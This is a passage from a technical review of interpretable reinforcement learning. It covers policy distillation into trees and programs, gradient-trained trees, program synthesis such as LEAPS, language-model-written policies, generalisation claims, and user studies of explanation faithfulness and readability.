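Recent work has applied these methods to harder tasks, where it is clearly difficult to keep a copy both small and accurate. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a network that reconnects parts of a power grid. The tree has 100 leaves and chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match with any of the top three actions counted. They also trained a much larger copy, a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total, but it agreed in only 63.3% of states. They suspect the training labels were to blame, because they had drawn three actions per state at random from the network's probabilities and the forest may have averaged over the conflicting labels.

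Trees meant to be checked by software can be much larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports about 1,800 tests per agent in trees of depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A person can still follow any single decision, which takes at most 15 or 20 tests, but can't understand the whole policy at once. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes copied trees after training to make them easier to read.

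Copies still perform worse than their teachers on some small tasks. In the *DiPRL* (2026) experiments, VIPER scored 0.55 against its teacher's 0.97 in DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door, and 164 against 283 in LunarLander. The features may explain the gap as much as the algorithm does. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* separates the two by fitting the same kinds of tree to DoorKey twice, once with positions relative to the agent and once with absolute coordinates. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of copy and found that none offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task, though that depends on how one measures readability.

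### A copy explains the copy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues against explaining a model with an approximation of it. A copy that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other copy is wrong somewhere, and a reader who can't tell where has no reason to trust it. Even a near-perfect copy may rely on entirely different features.

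The standard example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that approximated COMPAS, found that race was important in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this faulty logic, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. When features are correlated, an approximation can easily use one in place of another, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that such substitutions can hide a model's problems even when the approximation matches the model's predictions perfectly.

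In one such case, from Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper, the original rule is known. They used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's policy for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program chose the same amounts with 100% accuracy, but it doesn't reproduce the expert's reasoning, because none of its tests uses the number of days alone. The first test is whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5, and others subtract grain weight or biomass from nitrogen.

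VIPER's decision tree for Pong could not show whether its teacher relied on the opponent's paddle. The teacher, a DQN, received the whole screen, but the tree's inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle. The teacher may have relied on the opponent's paddle, since the performance of other deep Pong agents collapsed when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent.

A proof about a copied tree doesn't apply to the original network either. In simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that a starting position that defeated their tree did not defeat the network, so the fault came from the copying. They add that the network may have other faults. The later proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't establish whether the network is safe.

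The objection is partly too strong, because a reader can find where a copied policy is wrong, at least one state at a time. A computer can run the network and the tree side by side and flag every disagreement. A copy can also suggest faults that people then confirm in the original network. In Seaquest, for example, both the copy and the network failed to rescue the divers.

### Surrogate or replacement

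How much the objection matters depends on which model ends up in control. If the network keeps control and the tree serves as a surrogate, the tree has to match the network in the states the network will meet. DAgger and VIPER instead collect states that the tree reaches, which may include many that the network never would, and they usually keep the tree that earns the most reward rather than the one that agrees with the network most often. Someone who wants a surrogate should therefore measure its agreement with the network on fresh recordings of the network in control.

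The tree's mistakes can still be informative, because they lead to states that the network never reaches in ordinary play. For example, the faulty agent keeps trying to make item 2 once it holds one. From an empty start it never acquires item 2, so its own recordings don't show the fault. An early copy that makes item 2 by accident would reach state 0100, where the network's output, "make 2", would expose the fault.

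A surrogate may match the network less often in rare emergencies than in routine states, so average agreement isn't sufficient evidence that it is faithful. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found a similar gap in explanation models, whose fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups of people in the same dataset. The number of test states matters too. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) calculates how many examples are enough to infer agreement over a whole distribution from a sample. By a simple rule, if a tree matches the network in all $n$ independently drawn states, the true rate of disagreement is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After a thousand such matches, the tree could still disagree with the network in about three decisions per thousand, which is a lot for a controller that makes several decisions a second.

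If the tree replaces the network, it becomes the policy, so its agreement with the network no longer matters. It must instead perform well in the states it reaches itself, and any proof must cover the version of the tree that will run. Developers also avoid what *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls "double trouble", the need to debug both a model and its explanation.

The tree also needs its inputs when it runs. The Atari programs use object positions read from the game's memory. A robot with a camera can't read positions this way, so it would need a second neural network to find the objects, and the readable program would be only as reliable as that network's output.

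## Programs learned or written as the policy itself

Someone who wants a readable controller can search directly for a tree or program that earns a high reward. They may have no trained network to copy, or may not want to copy a network's faults. Among the works in Saulières's survey that search directly, 12 learn rules, 10 learn decision trees and only 3 learn programs.

### Why small edits break programs

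Gradient descent trains a network by changing each weight slightly in the direction that raises the reward, but a program can't be changed so slightly. The short program for the four-item task has two tests and three actions. There are 17 minimal edits to it: six change which item a test checks, nine change an action and two delete a "not". After any one of these edits, an agent that starts with nothing never finishes the task. With a limit of 100 steps, all 17 edited programs earn −100, the same as a program that does nothing useful. The reward therefore doesn't show when a search is one edit away from a perfect policy.

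### Trees trained by gradient

One way round this is to make the program smooth during training. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes-or-no test in a tree with a soft one:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \phi)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\beta$ gives each feature a weight, $\phi$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. The tree then mixes its two branches instead of choosing one:

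$$T(x) = \mu(x)\,T_{\text{yes}}(x) + (1 - \mu(x))\,T_{\text{no}}(x)$$

A small change in any parameter now changes the action probabilities slightly, so gradient descent works.

Silva and colleagues also asked which learning method suits such trees. They studied a row of four states in which the agent should move right from the first two and left from the others, so the ideal threshold is 2.5. With the rest of the tree set correctly, Q-learning's updates were zero at five thresholds, only one of which was correct. The updates from policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, were zero at only one threshold, very close to 2.5. Silva and colleagues therefore recommend policy gradients, although the evidence comes from a single tiny task.

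A soft tree is not yet readable, because every test can involve every feature and every leaf contributes to every decision. The last step makes the tree discrete by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each test, dividing the threshold by that weight, and keeping only the most probable action in each leaf.

This step can break the policy. Suppose a soft tree for the four-item task first tests whether the agent holds both ingredients, with a weight of 1.0 on item 3, a weight of 1.1 on item 4 and a threshold of 1.6. The test is correct because the weighted sum is 2.1 if the agent holds both and at most 1.1 otherwise. If the test passes, the agent makes item 1. If it fails, a second test has the agent make item 3 if it holds item 4, and item 4 if it doesn't. This tree is right in all eight states. The discrete version of the first test keeps only item 4, with a threshold of 1.6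 / 1.1 = 1.45. The feature is either 0 or 1, so the test always fails and the agent never makes item 1. The tree is reduced to "make 4 if it is missing, otherwise make 3", the faulty rule from the first section.

The published rule also picks the largest weight rather than the largest absolute weight, so, taken literally, it would discard a feature with a strong negative weight.

Silva and colleagues report that their approach matched or beat a neural network in every task, and that the discrete trees earned up to seven times the average reward of trees trained in batches. The discrete trees' scores are the relevant ones for a readable policy, since the soft trees are hard to read.

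*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the soft stage. Its method, DTPO, computes how the tree's outputs should change to increase the reward, then uses a standard tree-growing algorithm to fit a new hard tree to those changes. DTPO performed about as well as VIPER. In four of 17 tasks, one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

### Logic rules with weights

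Logic rules can be learned the same way. Each candidate rule gets a weight, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights until the useful rules have the most weight. NUDGE, a 2023 method by Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, learns such policies for games. It uses a trained network to help select candidate rules and then sets their weights by reinforcement learning, so it needs the network but doesn't simply copy its actions.

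Weights can carry information that the rules lack. Three rules are enough for the four-item task: "make 4 if it is missing" with a weight of 0.9, "make 3 if it is missing" with 0.6, and "make 1 if 3 and 4 are held" with 0.9. If the agent follows the applicable rule with the highest weight, it acts correctly in every state. In state 0000 the first two rules both apply, and the agent makes item 4 because 0.9 is larger than 0.6. Without the weights, a printed list of the rules doesn't determine what the agent does in 0000 or 0100.

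### LEAPS and the Karel language

Trees and simple rules can't easily express repetition. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, by Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), introduces LEAPS, which searches for programs with loops. They are written in Karel, a teaching language for a robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. The robot has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put one down) and five perceptions, which tell it whether the squares ahead, left and right are clear and whether there is a marker on its own square. This Karel-style program collects the markers along a corridor, except any on the last square:

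```
while front_is_clear:
    if markers_present:
        pick_marker
    move
```

LEAPS doesn't edit such text. It learns a space in which each program is a list of numbers, and searches that space.

1. Generate 50,000 random programs of up to 44 symbols.
2. Train an encoder to turn each program into a list of numbers, and a decoder to turn the list back into a program.
3. For a new task, sample many lists, decode them and run the resulting programs.
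4. Move the sampling towards the lists whose programs earned the most, and repeat.

The search works best if nearby lists give programs that behave alike. Similar text isn't enough, since "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" look different but do the same thing. The encoder and decoder therefore have three training objectives. One rewards them for reproducing the text. Another runs the original program $\rho$ and its reconstruction $\hat\rho$ from the same starting grids and averages

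$$R(\hat\rho, \rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{the first } t \text{ actions all match}\}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions in the longer run. If a run has ten actions and the reconstruction first goes wrong at the sixth, it scores 0.5. The third objective trains a separate network to predict the program's actions from the list of numbers, which pushes the encoder to record behaviour in the list.

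LEAPS did best or tied for best in five of six tasks against several neural and programmatic methods. The exception was Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every square. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the program for this task is longer and more complex than most of the random programs used in training.

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, then tested whether the learned space was needed. They used hill climbing on the program text, which starts from a random program, creates 250 variants by replacing a random part with a newly generated one, and moves to a better variant if there is one. Otherwise, it restarts from another random program. They also tried a better search algorithm, CEBS, in a learned space. Both searches had a budget of a million programs. The table gives average rewards, with 1 as the maximum.

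| Task | LEAPS | CEBS in a learned space | Hill climbing on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber, Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

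CEBS also solved all of the first six tasks, so the evidence against learned spaces comes from DoorKey and Snake, and from an experiment that ran the same hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 starting programs. For any target reward, the search on program text was at least as likely to reach it as the search in the learned space, and often much more likely. In DoorKey, picking up a marker earns a reward of 0.5 and opens a second room that contains the goal. The learned space contained programs that scored more than 0.5, but the searches there failed to find them.

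This seems compatible with the fragility of the four-item program, because hill climbing can replace a whole branch at once, tries 250 variants at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. Karel tasks such as DoorKey also reward partial success. Carvalho and colleagues found that neighbouring programs behaved about as similarly in the text space as in the learned one, so training had added little smoothness. The programs stay short in either case, because the search on text allows at most 45 symbols.

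### Policies written by language models

A language model can rewrite many lines at once and still produce code that runs, which random edits rarely do. Most of the recent systems use one in a loop of writing, testing and revising. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a system for multi-player games, the model improves on the three best programs so far, and a new program joins the permanent pool once it wins more than 60% of its games. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) checks each Python program for errors, plays it against copies of itself and returns the results to the model. The system in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) also has the model write code that summarises each episode, and explain in words how its latest attempt compares with earlier ones. Python suits these systems because language models know it well. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent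 Task Solving* (2025) notes that getting a model to keep to a special-purpose language is still a core limitation of the LLM-GS method.

The strongest results come from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated tasks. Codex wrote a Python policy for each task, then tested and revised it, using at most 1,600 episodes. Each finished program runs without a language model. The table shows averages over four tasks of each kind, and the cost of the version with source code.

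| Tasks | Standard network | Program, without source code | Program, with source code | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, win rate | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% | $17.13 |
| MiniGrid puzzles, success rate | 28.5% | 100% | 100% | $0.91 |
| Team coordination, return | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 | $26.17 |
| Landing and walking, return | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 | $13.93 |

These scores are slightly biased towards the programs, because they come from the same 100-episode tests that decided which version to keep. But this bias is too small to explain the gap, and the programs also needed far less practice. In a MiniGrid task with a locked door, Codex reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3, a network that learns its own model of the task, needed 400,000. Source code made little difference in most tasks. All of the tasks are public benchmarks, so the language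 model may already have known a lot about them.

Some revisions change only a number. A two-legged walker kept falling because its body moved ahead of its supporting foot. Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, and in the episode shown, the walker then stayed upright until time ran out.

Programs did worse on tasks that require precise control. DreamerV3 beat them on both walking tasks. On nine tasks where Codex worked only from recordings of simulated robots, its programs averaged 59.9, while the best other method averaged 80.6.

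Zhang and colleagues print three complete StarCraft programs. One has about 40 lines and won every game in its final tests. Another, for a battle with two types of unit on each side, has more than 170 lines.

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Many researchers have claimed that programs cope better than networks with situations they did not meet in training. The argument has three premises.

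1. Programs kept working on new race tracks and larger grids, where networks failed.
2. The programs and networks had comparable information and incentives, so the difference comes from the form of the policy.
3. A short program has little room to store accidental details of its training tasks, so its rules are more likely to hold elsewhere.

If all three are right, then programs generalise better because they are programs.

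Early evidence that programs generalize better than neural networks came from the racing programs that Verma and colleagues copied from networks in 2018. The programs completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. LEAPS found programs for StairClimber and Maze on grids at most 12 squares wide, and they scored perfectly on grids of 100 by 100. A network with the same perceptions scored 0.00 and 0.04 on the larger grids.

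*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), challenges the second premise. The racing networks were faster than the programs on their training tracks, so perhaps they crashed elsewhere because they had learned to drive too fast for sharper turns. The researchers retrained networks with a reward that gives less credit for speed:

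$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

$V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The original reward has $\beta = 1$, and the cautious one has $\beta = 0.5$. The table gives lap times and the share of cautious networks that completed each new track.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
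| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Caution clearly helps generalisation, but it doesn't fully explain the program's advantage, because on G-Track-1 the program was faster than the cautious networks and still generalised more reliably. The percentages also exclude the networks that never learned to complete their training track (17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg).

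The Karel result changed more. In StairClimber, the robot's perceptions can be identical going up and going down. A program can tell the difference because it resumes from the line it had reached, which works as a simple memory. The network in the LEAPS comparison also had a memory, but of a kind that is hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues instead used a simple network that receives the local perceptions and its own last action. The table shows average rewards on the small training grids and then on 100 by 100 grids.

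| Task | LEAPS program | Network with trained memory | Network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

With suitable inputs, the network generalised at least as well as the programs in every task. Local perceptions probably help both, because a robot that sees only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

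A third test, on leaving a tight parking space, was inconclusive. Two of 30 programs handled all 100 of the tighter test spaces, and no network did. But the average success rate was 16% for programs and 18% for networks.

Programs have a clearer advantage when a task calls for an algorithm that networks find hard to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with so few walls that following a wall no longer works and the agent has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a program that performs breadth-first search, which explores all squares one step away, then two steps away, and so on. The program solved both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 on each. This comparison is also uneven, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

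The newer programs also show that code can generalize as poorly as a neural network. Codex wrote a policy for avoiding moving obstacles that succeeded every time on an 8 by 8 grid, but in only 15% of episodes on a 6 by 6 grid with random starting positions. Zhang and colleagues then had Codex revise the program once from its source code, without running anything, and success rose to 100%. The same procedure was less reliable in StarCraft. Revising a program written for eight marines against nine produced win rates of 94% for ten against 11, 14% for five against six and 0% for 27 against 30.

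The general claim fails because much of the gap came from inputs, memory and rewards. A program can still express an algorithm that works at any size, if the search finds one, and someone can sometimes read a program and adapt it to a new task.

### When code stops being readable

The shorter StarCraft program controls three units that shoot from a distance against five that fight up close. Each unit shoots if it can and has waited long enough since its last shot, and otherwise keeps away from the enemy. It stores only the time, its last shot and its last move. A programmer could predict most of its actions from the code.

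The 170-line program has some rules that are just as clear. A long-range unit retreats if a close-range enemy comes within a distance of 2.8, or within 5.7 if it has fired in the last few steps. But the program carries 15 variables from one step to the next, so the same view of the battlefield can lead to different actions. It also contains rules for three other battles, and a reader has to use the length of the input to work out which rules apply. Zhang and colleagues' short excerpt has helpful comments that the full program lacks.

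The program for eight marines against nine contains a stranger rule. It moves marine 5 up, but only at the fourth step and only if marine 3 is directly behind it and less than 1.2 units away. What the rule does is easy to read, but its purpose isn't clear from the code. The same is true of many of the constants. For example, a reader can't tell whether changing the 2.8 to 3.5 would lose the battle.

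In other cases, the code is clear but most of the policy is in recorded data. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one program stores 48,000 recorded states and actions. To choose an action, it finds recorded states similar to the current one and fits a formula to what the robot did there. Nobody can predict how the robot will move by reading 48,000 examples. A similar program for a two-legged robot matched the recorded actions better than an earlier version did in states that led to high rewards, but when Zhang and colleagues ran it, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

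Line count is therefore a poor measure of readability. A better measure is whether a reader can predict what the agent will do in a new situation without running the code. Readers can't do this from the stored examples, however short the program is.

### Readable code with an opaque perception module

A Karel program, like the Atari programs copied from networks, receives its facts ready-made. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot might need an object-detection network to supply these facts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes an earlier system, Code as Policies, in which language models write robot programs that process the outputs of perception modules.

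A program that calls a neural network can still explain part of a policy, as long as the network doesn't make the whole decision. The program `return best_action(image)` explains nothing, because the network chooses the action. But "if the front is clear, move" explains how the robot acts on what it perceives, even if a network decides whether the front is clear. If the robot hits a wall, an engineer can check the recorded perception against the camera image. If the perception was wrong, the detector is at fault; otherwise, the program is.

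People can check "the front is clear" by looking at the image, but they can't check "best action" that way. A program with an opaque perception module explains how the agent acts on what it detects, to the extent that each detected fact means something people can verify. It doesn't explain why the detector made a mistake or when it will make another.

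## Tests of faithfulness and of human understanding

Whether readers can predict an agent's moves from an explanation is a question about people, so it takes experiments with people to answer it. Those experiments don't show whether the explanation is true, however. Three questions therefore need separate tests:

1. Does the explanation match the policy?
2. Can people use it to predict or diagnose the agent?
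3. Does using it improve a real task, such as deciding whether to deploy the agent?

People may read a graph correctly and learn something false from it, or they may misread a formula that is true of every run.

Saulières describes a similar division by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who distinguish computed measures, experiments with lay people, and experiments with experts doing the real task. Computed measures are far more common. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, only 55 include a user study of their method.

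### From single actions to whole episodes

Fidelity, the share of states in which an explanation gives the agent's action, can look better than it is. Suppose an explanation has a 95% chance of being right at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of being right throughout a 50-step episode is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

So its account of an episode contains 2.5 wrong actions on average, and about 92% of episodes have at least one wrong action in their account. It would need a fidelity of 98.6% to describe half of all episodes without a mistake, and 99.8% to describe nine in ten.

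Real mistakes are rarely independent. An explanation that is wrong at every step of one episode in twenty and right everywhere else also has a fidelity of 95%, but it describes 95% of episodes perfectly. Another explanation with the same fidelity might be wrong at two or three steps in every episode and so describe none perfectly. The share of episodes described without a mistake is therefore worth reporting alongside fidelity.

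Fidelity also tests each action separately, with the current state given. A supervisor often wants to know what the agent will do later. For $N$ recorded starting points, let $s^{(i)}_0$ be the starting state and $a^{(i)}_k$ the action the agent took $k$ steps later. If the explanation assigns that action the probability $\hat P$, its average accuracy at $k$ steps is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat P\bigl(a^{(i)}_k \mid s^{(i)}_0\bigr)$$

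$A_0$ is ordinary fidelity. In the four-item task, the three-group graph gives the right action in every state, so $A_0$ is 100%. But for an agent that starts with nothing, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are 50% and $A_3$ is 25%, because the graph has a misleading fork after "make 4". The four-group graph scores 100% at every step.

A third measure is the return lost when the explanation is run as an agent. Returns differ in scale between tasks, so Kohler and colleagues place each copy's return between that of a random agent and that of the original:

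$$G = \frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\text{random})}{J(\pi) - J(\text{random})}$$

$J$ is the average return, so a copy with the same average return as the original scores 1. A copy that scores above 1 may be a good replacement, but the higher score is a sign that it may not explain the original faithfully. Even a score of 1 doesn't prove that the copy behaves like the original, as Climent and colleagues' CartPole graphs showed.

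### Readability measured by a computer

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often count the nodes in a tree or the lines in a program instead. These counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula or a network, and they give parts of a policy that a reader rarely needs the same weight as parts needed for every decision. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues replaced these counts with two measures based on what Zachary Lipton calls simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's computations.

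One measure is the time a computer takes to choose an action, which approximates the effort of following a single decision. The other is the policy's size in bytes, which approximates the effort of reading all of it. In a large tree, following one decision can take much less effort than reading the whole policy, because each decision uses only a few of the tests.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers first "unfold" every policy into plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. For example, a linear policy for Mountain Car becomes three weighted sums, and the car takes the action with the highest one. One of them is

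$$0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. Without unfolding, the measures hardly distinguished small policies from large ones of the same kind, because optimised library code hides the difference.

The researchers applied the method to about 40,000 policies copied from trained networks. The copies were linear policies, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by time, but when judged by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and return was a network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong, by either measure. In Seaquest, where a state has 180 numbers, none of the copies reached the score the researchers had set for solving the game.

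Kohler and colleagues take these results as support for their measures, because earlier user studies found trees easier to understand than equations, and Lipton argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. The support is fairly weak, since one measure agrees with the user studies and the other with Lipton. A stronger test would be to time people as they work through some of the same policies and check whether they take longer on the ones that took the computer longer.

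Neither measure reflects what the variables in a program mean. A test on "feature 13" runs as fast as a test on the height of the ball. Replacing `holds_item_4` with `s[3]` in the four-item program would improve its size score but make it harder to read. The measures also don't yet suit programs with loops, whose unfolded length can change from one step to the next. Bashir and colleagues (2024) propose having a language model try to explain the program, but Kohler and colleagues consider this too slow for large experiments.

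### Reading a policy graph

McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS, which draws policy graphs with English labels, on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one frame from Mountain Car and either no graph or a graph made by one of three methods. The researchers first asked which node matched the frame, then revealed the right node and asked what the agent would do next. The table covers all 163 responses.

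| Graph shown | Responses | Right node | Right action | Both right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | 37 s |
| Topin and Veloso's | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 130 s |
| Zahavy and colleagues' | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 115 s |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 114 s |

The paper's abstract gives a larger gap, 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best method. Those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest to respond. Slower answers were usually better, but selecting them leaves out most of the participants, so 70% against 16% is the better summary.

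People without a graph did much worse than chance, which is one in three because the car has three actions. The obvious plan in Mountain Car fails, so comparing against this group makes any graph look good. People predicted the action no better than chance with Topin and Veloso's graph, and slightly better than chance with Zahavy and colleagues' graph.

The study doesn't show which features of CAPS helped people. The other two graphs had no text labels, which probably explains why people struggled to find the right node. But people who saw those graphs also did worse on the second question, when everyone knew the node. CAPS writes actions on the arrows, whereas Topin and Veloso put them in the nodes, and this may have helped too. Adding the same labels to all three graphs would separate these effects.

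The test used three frames from a single task whose state consists of two numbers. Its questions were only about the next action, so the test doesn't show whether people could follow the agent's strategy through the graph.

### Combining explanations

Giving people more information about an agent doesn't always help them understand it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people without training in AI into four groups and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that broke down the agent's expected reward by type, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The researchers scored each person's mental model of how the agent makes decisions. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither.

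The longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, reports, however, that combining the two explanations placed a disproportionate mental load on participants. In some situations, the people who saw both were worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action. Someone can therefore give a good general account of an agent and still fail to predict its next action, and a study that measures only one of these abilities can miss a failure in the other.

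Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, added saliency maps to video summaries of Pac-Man agents. People who saw clips of important moments understood the agents much better than people who saw typical ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, perhaps because the maps explain single frames, while most of the questions concerned the agents' overall behaviour.

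### Checking what a formula permits

Researchers often describe temporal-logic formulas as interpretable because each symbol has an exact meaning that can be put into words. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, but none had tested them on anyone other than their own authors.

They therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a starting position in a grid version of capture-the-flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to the operators "eventually" and "globally". The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases and earned money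 for correct answers.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found a single winning plan.

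This error is dangerous for anyone who uses a formula to judge safety. Readers who check only that a formula lets a robot reach its goal would approve the decision tree's formula from the navigation task, even though that formula also allows the robot to drive into the chaser.

The participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats. Accuracy also didn't depend significantly on the length of the specification, though all of them were short (17 to 49 symbols). People who knew more about formal methods did only slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.28).

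The question was also harder than most questions about an agent's behaviour, because it concerned every possible plan. Siu and colleagues re-examined data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had studied temporal logic and judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often, but again had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. In an older experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer with Z, another formal language, students interpreted 89% of the symbols correctly but only 63% of the incomplete operations, so knowing what the symbols mean is not enough to work out what they imply together.

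In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's checking through active learning, in which participants work through the material themselves. Accuracy averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and did not differ significantly between participants who had no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. The teaching method therefore doesn't seem to explain why these participants did better than those in the earlier study.

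Despite these results, some predicate-based explanations can be easy to use. In Sreedharan and colleagues' study, Sokoban players finished sooner when the explanation included the precondition they had missed. A missing precondition is one fact about one failed move, whereas the reader of a specification has to imagine all the behaviour it allows.

### Reading trees and programs

Silva and colleagues included a user study in the published version of their work on decision trees trained with gradients. The study compared policies in the form of a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. Participants found the tree and the list significantly easier to interpret than the network (p < 0.001). This supports the usual preference for trees, at least small ones. But a neural network is a weak baseline for interpretability, and the result doesn't show how well people would follow a tree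 with hundreds of tests.

There is less evidence of this kind for programs. Kohler and colleagues conclude that people can explain and edit the Python programs that INTERPRETER produces, but they made the edits they describe themselves, such as the line that sends the Seaquest submarine to the surface. These edits show that an expert who knows the game can repair such a program, but not how many other people could find the fault or predict the effect of the repair.

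Asking people to predict a program's next few actions would test their understanding better than asking them to edit it, because they can change a number in the program without understanding how it works.

### Maps and a pilot study with nine people

Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) point out in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* that Zahavy and colleagues did not test their method for reading DQN agents from t-SNE maps with anyone but themselves. Takagi's group considers such maps too complex for people outside the field, and designed a simpler display. A neural network compresses each game screen into a short list of numbers, and a clustering method that accounts for time picks out the main stages of play. The display shows each stage as a picture on a map and connects the pictures in order.

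Nine people with a background in computer science but no expertise in reinforcement learning tried the new display on five Atari games. They watched a recording of an agent and had to match it with one of six agents' paths. For each game, they did this once with the new display and once with ordinary animations of all six agents. Accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the two.

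The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Takagi and colleagues compared accuracy for each game separately, with nine answers per display. Even if the new display had raised the number of correct answers in a game from four to eight, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.13 on the test they used).

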